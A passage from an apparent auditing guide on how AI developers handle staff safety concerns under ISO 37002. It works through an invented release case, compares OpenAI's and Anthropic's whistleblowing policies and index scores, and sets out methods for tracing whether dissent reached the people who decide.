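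The company should also record what it learned. StoneTurn suggests turning a case into an anonymised training example. A developer could use the invented case to teach testers about elicitation and case handlers about release dates.

Vandekerckhove says organisations should keep records no longer than necessary, but should consider whether they still need them to protect someone or for legal proceedings. Only 60% of the organisations that answered the self-assessment question had instructions on retaining records after a case closes. A developer has a further reason to keep the technical part of a file, without personal details, for as long as the model is in use. If it deletes everything after 90 days, a handler who later checks whether anyone has reported the same problem won't find the earlier report.

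### Closing a case by referral

Vandekerckhove says that closing a case means reaching a finding about the report, but adds that a company can also close a case by documenting that it referred the report to another procedure. This is often sensible. If someone uses the whistleblowing channel to dispute their pay, the whistleblowing team gains little by keeping the case open while human resources deals with it. The recitals to the European Union's (2019) Whistleblowing Directive also list referral as a possible follow-up for reports that affect only the reporter's own rights.

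The company treats the researcher's report the same way, even though it affects many other people. The handler marks the case "closed: referred" on Friday 7 May, records the reason and tells the researcher which team now has the report.

Some companies seem to often mark a case as closed when they refer it to another department. NAVEX found that organisations closed between about 15% and 25% of reports within a day in 2025, depending on the category. Some of these cases were finished, but NAVEX warns that "all too often" another department is still investigating a case that the system shows as closed. It does not estimate how many of the closures within a day are like this, and it advises whistleblowing managers to keep following cases after referral.

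The table shows how the invented case unfolds from beginning to end.

| Date | What happens | What an auditor could say |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 4 May | The portal registers the full report | The company registered the report |
| Thursday 6 May | Two handlers complete triage and secure the logs | They documented their decision and protected the evidence |
| Friday 7 May | A handler refers the report, tells the researcher and closes the case | Referral is a permitted outcome, and the file explains it |
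| Monday 10 May | The review team assigns a reviewer, with an answer due on 28 May | The team is working to its normal target |
| Wednesday 12 May | The committee sees the score of 18 and recommends release; the chief product officer approves it | The committee followed the release procedure |
| Thursday 13 May | The company releases the model | The release had the required approval |
| Thursday 27 May | The reviewer repeats the test with tools and ten attempts, and the model solves 46 tasks | The review finished a day early |
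| Monday 31 May | The chief product officer reads the result | The concern arrived 18 days after the release |

The company could pass an audit of each clause 8 step, because it registered the report, documented the triage, sent the concern to people with the right expertise and recorded the closure. The review team and the release committee also followed their own procedures. But nobody was responsible for making sure the concern reached the chief product officer before the release. The company would have had the same problem even if it had been lucky and the repeated test had confirmed the original score.

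A strict auditor could object that the company did not deal with the report in the "proper and timely manner" that ISO describes. The company would probably reply that it closed the case in three days, when the median in NAVEX's data was 28. The auditor has the better argument, because the answer came too late to affect the decision. The dispute would be easier to settle if the audit criteria defined "timely".

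The company's performance figures may even improve. Speeki's performance indicators include the time taken to close cases and the proportion of out-of-scope cases the company sent to the correct process. A three-day closure lowers the average closing time, and if the company counts the researcher's concern as out of scope, the referral improves the second indicator too.

### What would have changed the outcome

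The handlers should have judged urgency against the release date. They could have worked backwards from the committee's meeting on Wednesday 12 May. If the committee receives its papers on the morning of Monday 10 May and repeating the test takes two working days, the reviewer would have to start on Thursday 6 May. The company would therefore need to finish triage and find a reviewer by the end of Wednesday 5 May. Its handlers finished triage on Thursday, well within their target but too late for the committee's papers.

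A suitable criterion is that the triage form must include the date the disputed decision takes effect, and the priority must reflect the time left. If the reporter doesn't know the date, the handler can look it up in the release calendar. Almost any concern at a busy developer will come shortly before some release, so the company should apply the faster timetable only to reports of potentially severe harm from that release.

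Ordinary case handling is unlikely to be fast enough for a concern about a release that is days away. In NAVEX's data, only 11% of organisations had a median closing time of less than ten days in 2025, down from 21% the year before. Even reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property took a median of 16 days to close. A company can warn the right person long before it closes a case, so these figures don't measure how quickly organisations acted on a threat. They still suggest that a developer needs a separate timetable for concerns this urgent.

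The referral should also have had a named owner and a return date, because a report can enter a shared queue without anyone reading it. The file should show which reviewer accepted the question, when they would reply, and who would take over if they were ill. Here, the answer would be due on the morning of 10 May. A reviewer who had not finished by then should say what they had found so far, because even a partial result could help the chief product officer.

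The European Union's Directive similarly says that a public authority that refers a report to another authority should ensure appropriate follow-up. This provision doesn't apply to referrals within a company, but an auditor could adopt the same idea as a criterion, so that the whistleblowing function remains responsible for checking what happens after a referral.

Finally, the company should have closed the case only after the decision-maker had answered the concern. The handler could have sent the chief product officer half a page on 5 May, explaining that the test gave the model no tools, that customers would have tools from 13 May, and that a reviewer would report back on 10 May. The chief product officer could then have postponed the release, launched without tools, or gone ahead and explained why. A reply of "Noted, thanks" would not have been enough, because it doesn't answer the concern.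 If no answer had arrived in time, the whistleblowing function could have used its direct access to the board.

Under this rule, the company could still release the model while the case was open, but the file would show that the chief product officer knew about the concern. The rule could overload decision-makers if it applied to every report, so it should cover only concerns that could change a decision they are about to make. Some cases would stay open longer, and a company that rewards fast closures would have to change its targets. It could measure the time until the concern reaches the decision-maker separately from the time until the case closes.

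The three changes work best together. If the handlers had only marked the report urgent, it could still have sat in the shared queue until Monday. A named reviewer with a return date might have produced the score of 46 in time, but the handler could have filed the score without telling the chief product officer. If the company had only kept the case open, the release could still have gone ahead on 13 May. An auditor would, however, have found an open case with no answer from the decision-maker.

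With all three changes, the reviewer starts work on 6 May and the score of 46 goes into the committee's papers on 10 May. The chief product officer postpones the release on 11 May and gives reasons, and the handler closes the case the next day. The case takes eight days to close instead of three. ISO 37002, as Vandekerckhove describes it, allows all of this but doesn't specifically recommend it, so an auditor who wants to require it has to add it to the criteria.

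## Reading OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies against the standard

The developer in the last case is fictional, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies on how their staff can raise safety concerns. An auditor can compare these policies with ISO 37002 clause by clause before requesting anything from either company. This establishes what each company has promised to do with a concern, and so which promises it could later break.

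### Which companies publish a policy

OpenAI was the first to publish a policy, a three-page document released in October 2024. On 12 January 2026 it replaced this with a 13-page version. The new version is the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who raise concerns. Anthropic's policy, published on 4 December 2025, covers noncompliance with its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

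Anthropic has since revised its policy, releasing the new version internally in February 2026. According to the company's survey response for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, the revision adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. The institute scored a version dated 24 March. An auditor looking at cases from early 2026 needs both the earlier policy and the revised one.

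The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and found no full whistleblowing policy from the other seven developers it graded. Google describes reporting channels in its public code of conduct. Meta has an internal Whistleblower and Complaint Policy but publishes only a summary. xAI has described its policy to the institute but has not released it. Mistral says it has a policy, and Alibaba's code of ethics mentions reporting to a compliance officer. The institute found nothing from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

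Meta is also drafting a procedure for reports of catastrophic danger or noncompliance with its safety framework. Every report will go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Few companies are this specific about who will receive a concern. If the Chief AI Officer also approves releases, the procedure would deliver concerns to the person who makes release decisions, but someone else should then decide when a case is closed.

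### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from "AI Safety Concerns". It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to an investigation team, which gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator discusses the findings with departments such as human resources, then reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". The reporter gets an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. In some cases, such as those about retaliation or harassment, the company may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

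An auditor would recognise most of this from clause 8. The alignment with a manager deserves the most scrutiny, because the policy doesn't rule out a manager who had a stake in the matter. The conflict check comes earlier, when OpenAI assigns the report.

The safety route has a much wider scope. It covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society, which is close to ISO's definition of wrongdoing. OpenAI's examples include gaps in red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave, and insufficient safeguards against known misuse. A researcher could therefore report weak elicitation without alleging that anyone did wrong.

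OpenAI's review also has an unusual purpose, which is to determine whether "the right decision makers" are deciding, or have decided, based on "sufficient information". This is nearly the question our auditor asked at the start, and it centers the procedure on the decision-maker, a role that is not among ISO's defined terms.

The procedure is defined much more loosely than its purpose. The compliance team reviews the concern with relevant experts. They may conclude that it raises a business or policy decision already being made "with appropriate stakeholder involvement", or they may escalate the concern "as appropriate" to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI adds that none of this is a formal investigation.

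In the case of the engineer who found that a test used the wrong version of a model, the executives and head of safety who approved the release had seen a passing result but didn't know it came from the wrong version. A reviewer who checked only that the right people took part could still conclude that involvement was appropriate. The phrase "sufficient information" should cover this case, as long as the reviewer asks whether the decision-makers knew about the wrong version. An auditor should look for that fact in the file, because a list of attendees doesn't show what they knew.

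A concern escalated to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may also fail to reach whoever makes the final decision, because the company's leadership can override the group. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove that power.

OpenAI says it keeps the review informal because safety concerns are "high context" and people can disagree about them in good faith. This is sensible, since an investigation into conduct may never answer the technical question. But the review also lacks several protections that the misconduct route provides, and these have little to do with formality. OpenAI sets no date for acknowledging a safety concern or updating the person who raised it, and it doesn't mention a conflict check on the experts, who may well have worked on the test. Compliance promises to tell the reporter when the review has ended, but to share outcomes only "to the extent appropriate".

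If the engineer reports on Monday 5 April and OpenAI treats the matter as misconduct, OpenAI should acknowledge the report by Wednesday and send an update by 5 May. If OpenAI treats it as a safety concern, no deadline applies. In either case, OpenAI could go ahead with the release on Friday 9 April without breaking its policy.

An engineer may also have to choose a route without knowing whether a violation was intentional. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as a safety concern, and intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. A skipped test could be either. The auditor should read a sample of cases from the safety route and check whether any contained signs of intent that nobody followed up.

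Before staff escalate a disagreement, OpenAI asks them to reflect on whether the decision had good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate behind it. This is fair advice for someone who took part in the discussion, but an engineer who didn't can't answer those questions, and a cautious one might take the advice as a hint to drop the matter. OpenAI does tell staff that they can escalate a concern at any time.

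### Anthropic's route through one officer

Anthropic's December policy covers only staff reports of suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is why AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it "partial". Violations of law and other misconduct fall under a broader internal policy, which Anthropic has not published. ISO 37002 allows a scope this narrow, but outsiders cannot tell what happens to a safety concern that does not involve a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

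The scope also changes whenever the framework does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Its first section contains recommendations for the whole industry, which one company can hardly breach. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised version 3.0 for retreating from earlier commitments to pause development. Once Anthropic withdraws a commitment, staff can no longer use this channel to report a breach of it, even though some may think the withdrawal itself most needs reporting. OpenAI's wider definition avoids this problem.

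Under the December text, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the framework. AIWI identified the officer at the time as Jared Kaplan. This has an advantage over OpenAI's arrangement because the officer understands the tests and may have the authority to change the decision, or may work closely with someone who does. Concerns can reach the officer immediately, without a compliance team that might misjudge or summarise them first.

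The officer may not be impartial, having possibly recommended or approved the release. Anthropic sends reports about the officer's conduct to its President instead, but that rule would not cover the engineer's report about the wrong model version. The President is also a senior executive, so this alternative helps less when the executives agreed on the release together than when the officer is the problem. An auditor should ask who handles a report about a decision the officer took part in.

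Anthropic's board receives periodic updates on all cases. OpenAI's directors hear about a concern only if somebody judges it serious enough, so a misjudgement by the compliance team can keep a case from them entirely. Anthropic's rule makes that less likely, but its updates, like SB 53's quarterly reports, may arrive too late to affect an imminent release, or may include a concern in a total without describing it.

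The December policy also advises people to leave protected technical details out of their reports. This is reasonable, because anonymous reports pass through software from an outside vendor, NAVEX, and the details of an unreleased model are worth stealing. But those details are often the whole concern. Without them, the engineer's report becomes "a recent test may not have met the policy's requirements", and no executive could act on that before Friday. The advice can work if the officer collects the details through a secure internal system on the same day. The auditor should compare the date of each report with the date the officer first saw the evidence.

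### The policies by clause

The table follows the order of ISO 37002. The entries for Anthropic come from the December 2025 text, except the deadlines, which come from the institute's scoring of the revised policy.

| Clause | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: safety concerns | Anthropic: framework noncompliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 Scope | Breaches of law or company policy, and health and safety risks at work | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm | Suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy |
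| 5.1.1 The board | Audit committee may hear of serious allegations | Safety and Security Committee may receive a concern | Periodic updates on all cases |
| 5.3.2 Who runs it | Compliance, with an investigation team | Compliance, with subject-matter experts | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the President if the report concerns the officer |
| 7.5.5 Confidentiality | Need-to-know sharing and an anonymous line | The same | Anonymous reports through NAVEX, with advice to omit protected technical details |
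| 8.2 Receiving | Aims to acknowledge within two business days | No deadline | No deadline |
| 8.3 and 8.4.1 Assessing and addressing | Conflict check, fact-finding, and a decision on whether there was a breach | Review of whether the right people have enough information, with escalation "as appropriate" | Handling by the officer |
| 8.4 Protection | Ban on retaliation, and a possible check after closure in some cases | Ban on retaliation | Ban on retaliation |
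| 8.5 Concluding | Update within 30 days and as much of the outcome as privacy and law allow | Notice that the review has ended | No deadline for feedback |
| 9 Evaluation | No commitment | No commitment | Monitoring, with internal and external reviews |

A company can fail only some of the items in the table. On the safety route, OpenAI says it *will* review concerns with relevant experts and *will* tell the reporter when the review ends. An auditor could fail it for closing a case without consulting an expert or without telling the reporter. But OpenAI says only that compliance *may* escalate a concern, so it could escalate no concerns and still follow its policy. An auditor who wants to know whether concerns reach decision-makers has to add a criterion for escalation.

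Anthropic's most useful commitment for an auditor concerns clause 9. In December 2025, AIWI described Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its internal whistleblowing system. Anthropic did not specify what it would measure or who would conduct the external reviews. The auditor can ask for the latest review, and Anthropic would find it hard to explain not having one after a year or so.

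### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The best-known comparison of AI companies with ISO 37002 predates both of these policies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute scored seven companies from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five categories. It scored ISO 37002 the same way, in a column headed "gold standard". ISO 37002 got 8.35, OpenAI 3.56, Anthropic and Meta 2.44 each, xAI 2.32 and Google DeepMind 1.54. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai, scored 0. People still quote these results, but the scores are a poor guide to the companies' current policies.

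The scores are also a weaker measure of conformity with ISO 37002 than the column heading suggests. The institute scored both the companies and the standard against its own list of 29 points. The standard itself lost marks, for example scoring 4 for a right to appeal and 3 for independent certification. A company could therefore follow every recommendation in ISO 37002 and still score well below 10.

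The overall scores are also not quite comparable. Each company's score is the mean of five category averages, while ISO's is the mean of four, because the institute marked the AI-specific category as not applicable to a general standard. Leaving that category out for everyone gives OpenAI about 3.4, Meta about 3.0 and Anthropic about 1.9, so Anthropic and Meta are no longer tied. Giving ISO a zero for AI-specific provisions, as Meta received, would cut the standard's score to 6.7. The row on prohibited forms of retaliation is inconsistent with the averages for its category and is best not relied on.

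Deadlines need the most care in scoring. The Future of Life Institute gave ISO 37002 full marks for requiring acknowledgement within seven days and 6 out of 10 for feedback within three months. Both limits come from the EU Whistleblowing Directive, not ISO 37002. Without credit for them, ISO 37002's score would fall to about 7.5.

The standard also scored 8 out of 10 for monitoring retaliation for at least twelve months after an investigation. Before relying on that score, an auditor with a paid copy should check whether the text specifies the twelve-month minimum.

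The Future of Life Institute dropped the ISO column in its next edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. In the 2026 edition, the institute describes the list more fairly by explaining that its points derive from ISO 37002, the ICC guidelines and the Directive together, and by calling all three the gold standard.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
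| Google DeepMind | 1.54 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.56 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.44 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.32 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Much of the improvement in the table did not come from better published policies. OpenAI gained more than a point between July and December 2025 while its published policy stayed the same. Anthropic nearly doubled its score in those months, although Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that it had no public policy when the institute gathered its evidence for December. The difference was that Anthropic had now answered the institute's survey. In July, the institute had published answers from only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI.

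The institute scores survey answers alongside published documents, and gives zero where it has no information. This rewards companies for answering its survey, which may be good, but the results can be odd. In 2026 Google DeepMind, which has no public whistleblowing policy, scored higher than OpenAI, which has the longest one. Nobody outside Google can check its answers against the policy they describe.

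An outsider can compare OpenAI's survey answer with its published policy, and the two don't fully match. In the survey, OpenAI selected the answer that it fully protects disclosures to external parties, which in the question include journalists. It added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. The policy mentions protection for going to the media only in its European Union appendix, and only in limited circumstances. The Future of Life Institute seems to have noticed the mismatch, since it gave OpenAI 5 out of 10 on this point.

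Other scores for OpenAI are harder to reconcile with its policy. In 2026 the institute gave the company 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, after 10 in both earlier editions. Yet OpenAI states that its Integrity Line lets it communicate with reporters while keeping them anonymous. The institute also gave 0 for protecting reports to regulators about AI risk, although the policy protects reports to any authorised agency and refers staff to the California Attorney General's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues.

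Some errors also favour OpenAI, which got 10 out of 10 for both deadlines. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within two days, whereas the institute's criterion is that it must, and neither deadline covers the safety route. For the reports that matter most to an AI safety index, both scores should probably have been 0.

Google DeepMind's 2026 scores contain an arithmetic error, since all four of its AI-specific points are 10 but the category average is listed as 9. If the four scores are right, its overall average is 5.8 and it leads the table. Correcting OpenAI's score for two-way anonymity to 10 would raise its overall average to 5.6, roughly level with Anthropic. The order of the top three therefore means very little. Corrections of this size would not close the gap between those three and xAI, although that gap too reflects what each company chose to disclose.

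### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessments

AIWI began its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories. The campaign rates companies' openness on two levels: publishing the policy, and then publishing evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and how satisfied reporters are. AIWI points out that the rating does not measure the quality of the policy.

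In a separate assessment of content, AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy against Transparency International's best-practice principles and the EU Directive. It also used the Future of Life Institute's data to compare the policy with what the company had reported about its practices. ISO 37002 was not one of the benchmarks, although Transparency International designed its self-assessment framework to align with the ISO guidelines. Vandekerckhove was among the expert reviewers.

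AIWI sent its findings to OpenAI before publishing them. AIWI later judged that OpenAI's new policy significantly or partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. The improvements were the larger role for the compliance team, the separate category for safety concerns, and the new timelines. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the findings arrived, so the count does not measure AIWI's influence.

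Many of the remaining gaps fall under clauses that an ISO 37002 audit would cover anyway. AIWI found no explanation of how independent the compliance team is from the legal department and executives, no way to appeal an outcome, and no performance indicators or regular reports to the board. Only staff covered by the EU appendix can see that OpenAI needs their consent before disclosing their identity. The policy also doesn't explicitly commit OpenAI to several of SB 53's duties, including monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors.

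AIWI and the institute disagree about one of these gaps. AIWI found no separate process for misconduct by senior leaders, while the institute gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for having a channel to report them. AIWI is right about the policy, which offers staff no such channel and mentions only that the company may notify its audit committee. In the survey, however, OpenAI listed a board member or committee among the people who can receive reports, so the channel may exist even though the policy omits it. An auditor could settle the question by asking an employee how they would report the chief executive.

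These assessments are not independent confirmation of each other. AIWI's *AI Companies* lists the Future of Life Institute, Transparency International and Vandekerckhove as supporters of the campaign, and AIWI's review drew on the institute's data. The assessors are knowledgeable and open about their aims, but they share a view of what a good policy contains, so an error in that view would show up in all of their work.

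AIWI also argues that companies that keep their policies private are unlikely to have stronger systems than OpenAI. That may be true, but secrecy is weak evidence for it. A company could keep a bad policy private to avoid criticism, but it could also keep a good one private out of habit or on legal advice.

### What a policy cannot tell an auditor

Besides its policy for employees, OpenAI may have an internal manual that, for example, sets a two-day limit for safety concerns and names the executive who must answer them. AIWI allows for this possibility throughout its assessment. An auditor who has read only the policy should write that it contains no commitment to a deadline, rather than that OpenAI has none. The omission still matters, because an employee deciding whether to speak up would not have read the manual either.

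The auditor also cannot tell from the text whether a company keeps its promises or whether anyone could enforce them. According to AIWI, internal policies usually create no enforceable rights in the United States because most technology companies can dismiss staff at will. A company's ban on retaliation may add nothing to existing legal protection.

A company's wider conduct can also weaken a decent policy. Meta scored 4.7 in 2026, more than twice its score of the previous December. But the Future of Life Institute warned that Meta had undermined its policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The dispute doesn't prove that Meta's whistleblowing channels fail, because it is about a book and not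 a report made through them, but staff wondering whether to trust those channels will have heard about it.

The widest gap is in how people use their discretion. Suppose two compliance officers at OpenAI receive the engineer's message on Monday. One calls the executive that afternoon, and the executive postpones the release. The other sees that the right people approved the release, concludes that stakeholder involvement was appropriate and tells the engineer on Thursday that the review is over. Both have followed the policy, so reading it would not reveal which response an engineer would get.

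Published statistics would narrow this gap a little. The institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing figures, and AIWI reports that Anthropic has informally shared some information about the use of its system. The usual figures are the numbers of reports and closures, which would be identical for the two compliance officers. It would be more informative to publish how many safety concerns were open when the company approved a release, and how many of them the person approving it had answered.

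## Testing whether a disagreement reached the people who decide

An auditor has to compare two sets of records to find out how many safety concerns were open when a company approved a release, and how many of them the approver had answered. One set shows what staff reported, and the other shows what executives read before they decided. Different teams usually keep them. The auditor should start with ISO 37002's own checks on how well the system works, in clauses 5.1.1 and 9.

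### What leaders learn from ISO's own checks

Clause 5.1.1 covers the board's oversight. Vandekerckhove says leaders should review operational information and oversee the impartiality and effectiveness of investigations, protection and corrective actions. Clause 9 covers evaluation, which consists of monitoring and measurement (including indicators, 9.1.2), internal audit (9.2) and management review (9.3).

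These checks assess the whistleblowing system. ISO defines monitoring as determining the status of "a system, a process or an activity", and performance as a measurable result. Directors who see only case numbers and closing times could ask good questions about staffing without learning that a safety test used the wrong version of a model.

An internal auditor comes closer to testing whether a disagreement reached the people who decide, because auditors open case files. But they usually read them months later, and they might report to the board that one file in ten gave no reason for the triage decision. In a management review, executives typically look at trends, indicators and audit findings to decide whether to change the system. Even the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires can reach directors after a model's release.

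A company can follow the guidance, as Vandekerckhove describes it, without any single concern reaching the board or the person who approves releases. To find out whether a particular concern reached them, the auditor has to trace it. The company is free to go further than the guidance. A director who oversees impartiality could, and probably should, ask to read five case files. The company could also add an indicator under clause 9.1.2 for the share of concerns that the decision-maker answered before the disputed decision took effect.

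### From the concern to the decision

In a forward trace, the auditor starts with a concern in the log and follows it to the decision paper, the document that the decision-maker reads before approving something. The auditor makes four checks.

| Check | Evidence | The trace fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Times on the log entry, on each message that passed the concern on, and on the approval | The concern arrived after the approval, or too late for anyone to act on it |
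| Recipient | The signed approval, and the address lines of the messages | The concern stopped with a deputy, a committee member or a shared inbox |
| Substance | The original report beside every later version of it | A fact that could have changed the decision dropped out |
| Answer | A dated reply that gives reasons | The reply is missing, came after the release or answers a different question |

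The auditor should identify the decision-maker from the signed approval, since an organisation chart may name someone who delegated the decision months ago.

Substance is the hardest of the four to check. Suppose the engineer wrote that the dangerous-capability test ran on the 3 March version of the model, but Friday's release is the 28 March version, which is much stronger at related tasks. The case handler passes this on as "possible mismatch between tested and released versions". A coordinator compiling comments from six teams then writes "minor documentation queries, none blocking" in the decision paper. Each person shortened the text in good faith, but the executive can no longer tell that Friday's model is untested.

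Before reading any summaries, the auditor should list the facts in the original report that could change the decision, then look for them in each later version. The auditor can also show the final summary to an engineer from another team and ask what they would check before approving the release. If the model version was one of the listed facts and the engineer doesn't mention it, the summary has lost the substance of the report.

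The right text can also be on page 140 of an appendix, and access logs may show that the executive opened the file but not that they read that page. Before showing the executive the file, the auditor can ask what they knew about the concern at the time. Memories change once people know how a release turned out, so a record from that week deserves more weight than their recollection. The best evidence is a written answer that mentions the 3 March version, because the executive could hardly have replied to a fact they had never seen. It shows that the company both delivered and considered the concern.

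### How many concerns to trace

An auditor with 40 concerns in the log may want to trace only some of them. To illustrate the risk, suppose that 4 of the 40 never reached a decision-maker. A random sample of 10 leaves 30 concerns unchecked, and the auditor finds nothing wrong if all four lost concerns are among those 30. The chance of that is

30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30.

So the auditor would miss all four about 30% of the time. A sample of 20 reduces that chance to 20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37, or about 5%. But if only one concern was lost, a sample of 20 would miss it half the time.

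Sampling works well for questions about usual practice, such as whether handlers normally record their reasons. But it can easily miss a few lost concerns, any one of which might have stopped a release, so the auditor should check all 40. A first pass that looks only for the date, the recipient and a written answer might take half an hour per concern, or 20 hours in total. The auditor can then trace the doubtful ones in full. If the log holds hundreds of concerns, the auditor could check every one that involves potentially severe harm and sample the rest.

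### From the decision back to the dissent

A forward trace can't find a concern that nobody logged, so the auditor also works backwards from a release decision, looking for disagreement that existed when the decision-maker approved the release.

The auditor first establishes exactly when the approval happened and collects everything the decision-maker had received by then, including slides, attachments and message threads. It's best to save this collection before searching for dissent, so that nobody can add to it afterwards. The auditor then searches four places:

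- **Review comments.** People often object in the margins of a test plan or a draft safety report. The document's owner may have marked the comment as resolved, so the auditor should ask the person who wrote it whether they were satisfied.
- **Test reports.** The version history may show that "inconclusive" in the second draft became "passed" in the fourth. There may be a good reason, such as a repeated test, and someone should be able to produce it.
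- **Messages.** The auditor can search the channels that the release team used in the two weeks before the approval. A wider search would intrude on people's privacy and might teach staff to stop writing candidly.
- **Interviews.** A useful question for the people who ran the tests is what they wanted the approver to know. The auditor should include people who have since left the team.

Some complaints are not technical safety disagreements. A message like "Shipping blind again" might be a serious objection or a joke, and only its author can say which. Two auditors should classify the material separately, using a written definition, and then compare results. They can set aside disagreements that ended with the objector satisfied, because an approver doesn't need to hear about every question colleagues have settled.

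For each remaining disagreement, the auditor checks whether the material the decision-maker received included it and whether the decision-maker answered it. If it wasn't included, the auditor asks whether the decision-maker heard about it some other way, then looks for the point where it stopped being passed on. In the invented case that a handler closed by referral, a forward trace would have ended in the review team's queue. A backward trace would have shown that the committee saw a score of 18 but nothing about the missing tools.

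If the auditor looks only at releases that went badly, every ignored warning will seem obvious in hindsight. The selection should therefore include some releases that went well and at least one with no logged concerns, along with decisions that never went through a release committee, such as dropping a test or loosening a safeguard.

### Estimating the concerns that nobody found

The log and the backward search will each miss some concerns, but the overlap between them gives a rough idea of how many. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. They mark and release the fish from one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second.

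Suppose, again as an illustration, that the log holds 24 concerns about last year's releases. A separate search finds 15, of which 6 are also in the log. The log therefore contains 6 of the 15 concerns from the search, or 40%. If it contains 40% of all concerns, the total is

24 × 15 / 6 = 60.

The auditor has seen 33 different concerns (24 + 15 − 6), so the estimate implies that another 27 appear in neither source.

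This calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that the search is just as likely to find a logged concern as an unlogged one, which is often false. A determined engineer may file a report, write review comments and complain in a chat, while a hesitant colleague mentions the problem once. The search then finds logged concerns more easily than unlogged ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. For example, if the search found 6 of the 24 logged concerns (25%) but only 9 of 76 unlogged ones (12%), the figures above would be the same, but the true total would be 100.

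The estimate can also be too high. Some people may use the portal because they don't want to object in front of colleagues, so their concerns rarely appear in comments or messages. If the search found 25% of logged concerns and 50% of unlogged ones, the true total would be only 42. Failing to recognise that a log entry and a chat message describe the same problem also makes the estimate too high.

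In most companies the first bias is probably stronger, so 60 is more likely to be too low than too high. The estimate also changes considerably with one match more or less. Five matches instead of six would give 72, and seven would give about 51. Both sources must cover the same teams, releases and months, and the person searching shouldn't see the log beforehand. The auditor can use the result to argue that the log is seriously incomplete, but shouldn't report that exactly 27 concerns are missing.

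### Rules written for technical dissent

The traces show what happened to a disagreement, but the auditor also needs criteria for what should have happened. Two government agencies have detailed rules on technical dissent that can supply these criteria. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets its staff and contractors file a "differing professional opinion" against an established technical, legal or policy position, under a revised directive (NRC, 2023). NASA's governance handbook (NASA, 2023) describes a similar process called Formal Dissent. A team member who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or ask for a formal review by higher management.

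Both agencies want the disagreement in writing. At the NRC, the submitter describes the agency's position, how their view differs, what could happen if the agency doesn't adopt that view, and possible alternatives. A review panel then writes a short summary of the issues and asks the submitter to agree to it. At NASA, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, then their positions, reasons and recommendations. Either rule would have stopped the summary "minor documentation queries" from reaching the executive, because the engineer would not have agreed to it.

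The agencies get independent advice in different ways. The NRC uses a panel that normally has three members, one chosen from a list the submitter can provide. Panel members should have no authority over the submitter and, as far as possible, no part in forming the disputed position. They must also ignore the submitter's qualifications and possible motives. This rule would help a researcher whose report mixes a safety concern with a personal grievance.

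NASA relies on its Technical Authorities, specialists in engineering, safety and health whom it appoints and funds separately from the projects they oversee. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) traces the idea to the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The board wanted an engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. These specialists guide a dissenter through the process and make sure someone documents the result. An AI developer's safety team could play this role if its budget doesn't depend on the people who want to launch.

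A named person rules on the disagreement. At the NRC, this is normally the head of the office that produced the disputed document, and the panel's report does not bind them. The office head has a stake in the answer but does not write the report, much like a head of safety who answers a concern without controlling the case. At NASA, the two sides present their views together to the next level of management, so the first person to rule on the dissent is above the one who made the decision.

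The decision-maker then has to explain the result. An NRC decision must be detailed enough for an independent reader to understand its basis. A NASA manager who rejects a dissent must explain why to the dissenter and to higher-level managers. Dissenters can appeal as far as the Administrator at NASA, and to the executive director or the Commission at the NRC. The NRC doesn't let contractors appeal.

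When NRC staff send the Commission a document that someone has formally disputed, they must enclose the case file, but the signer can choose whether to mention the dispute in the document's text. A busy reader could easily overlook an enclosure the text doesn't mention, so a criterion for AI developers should be stricter.

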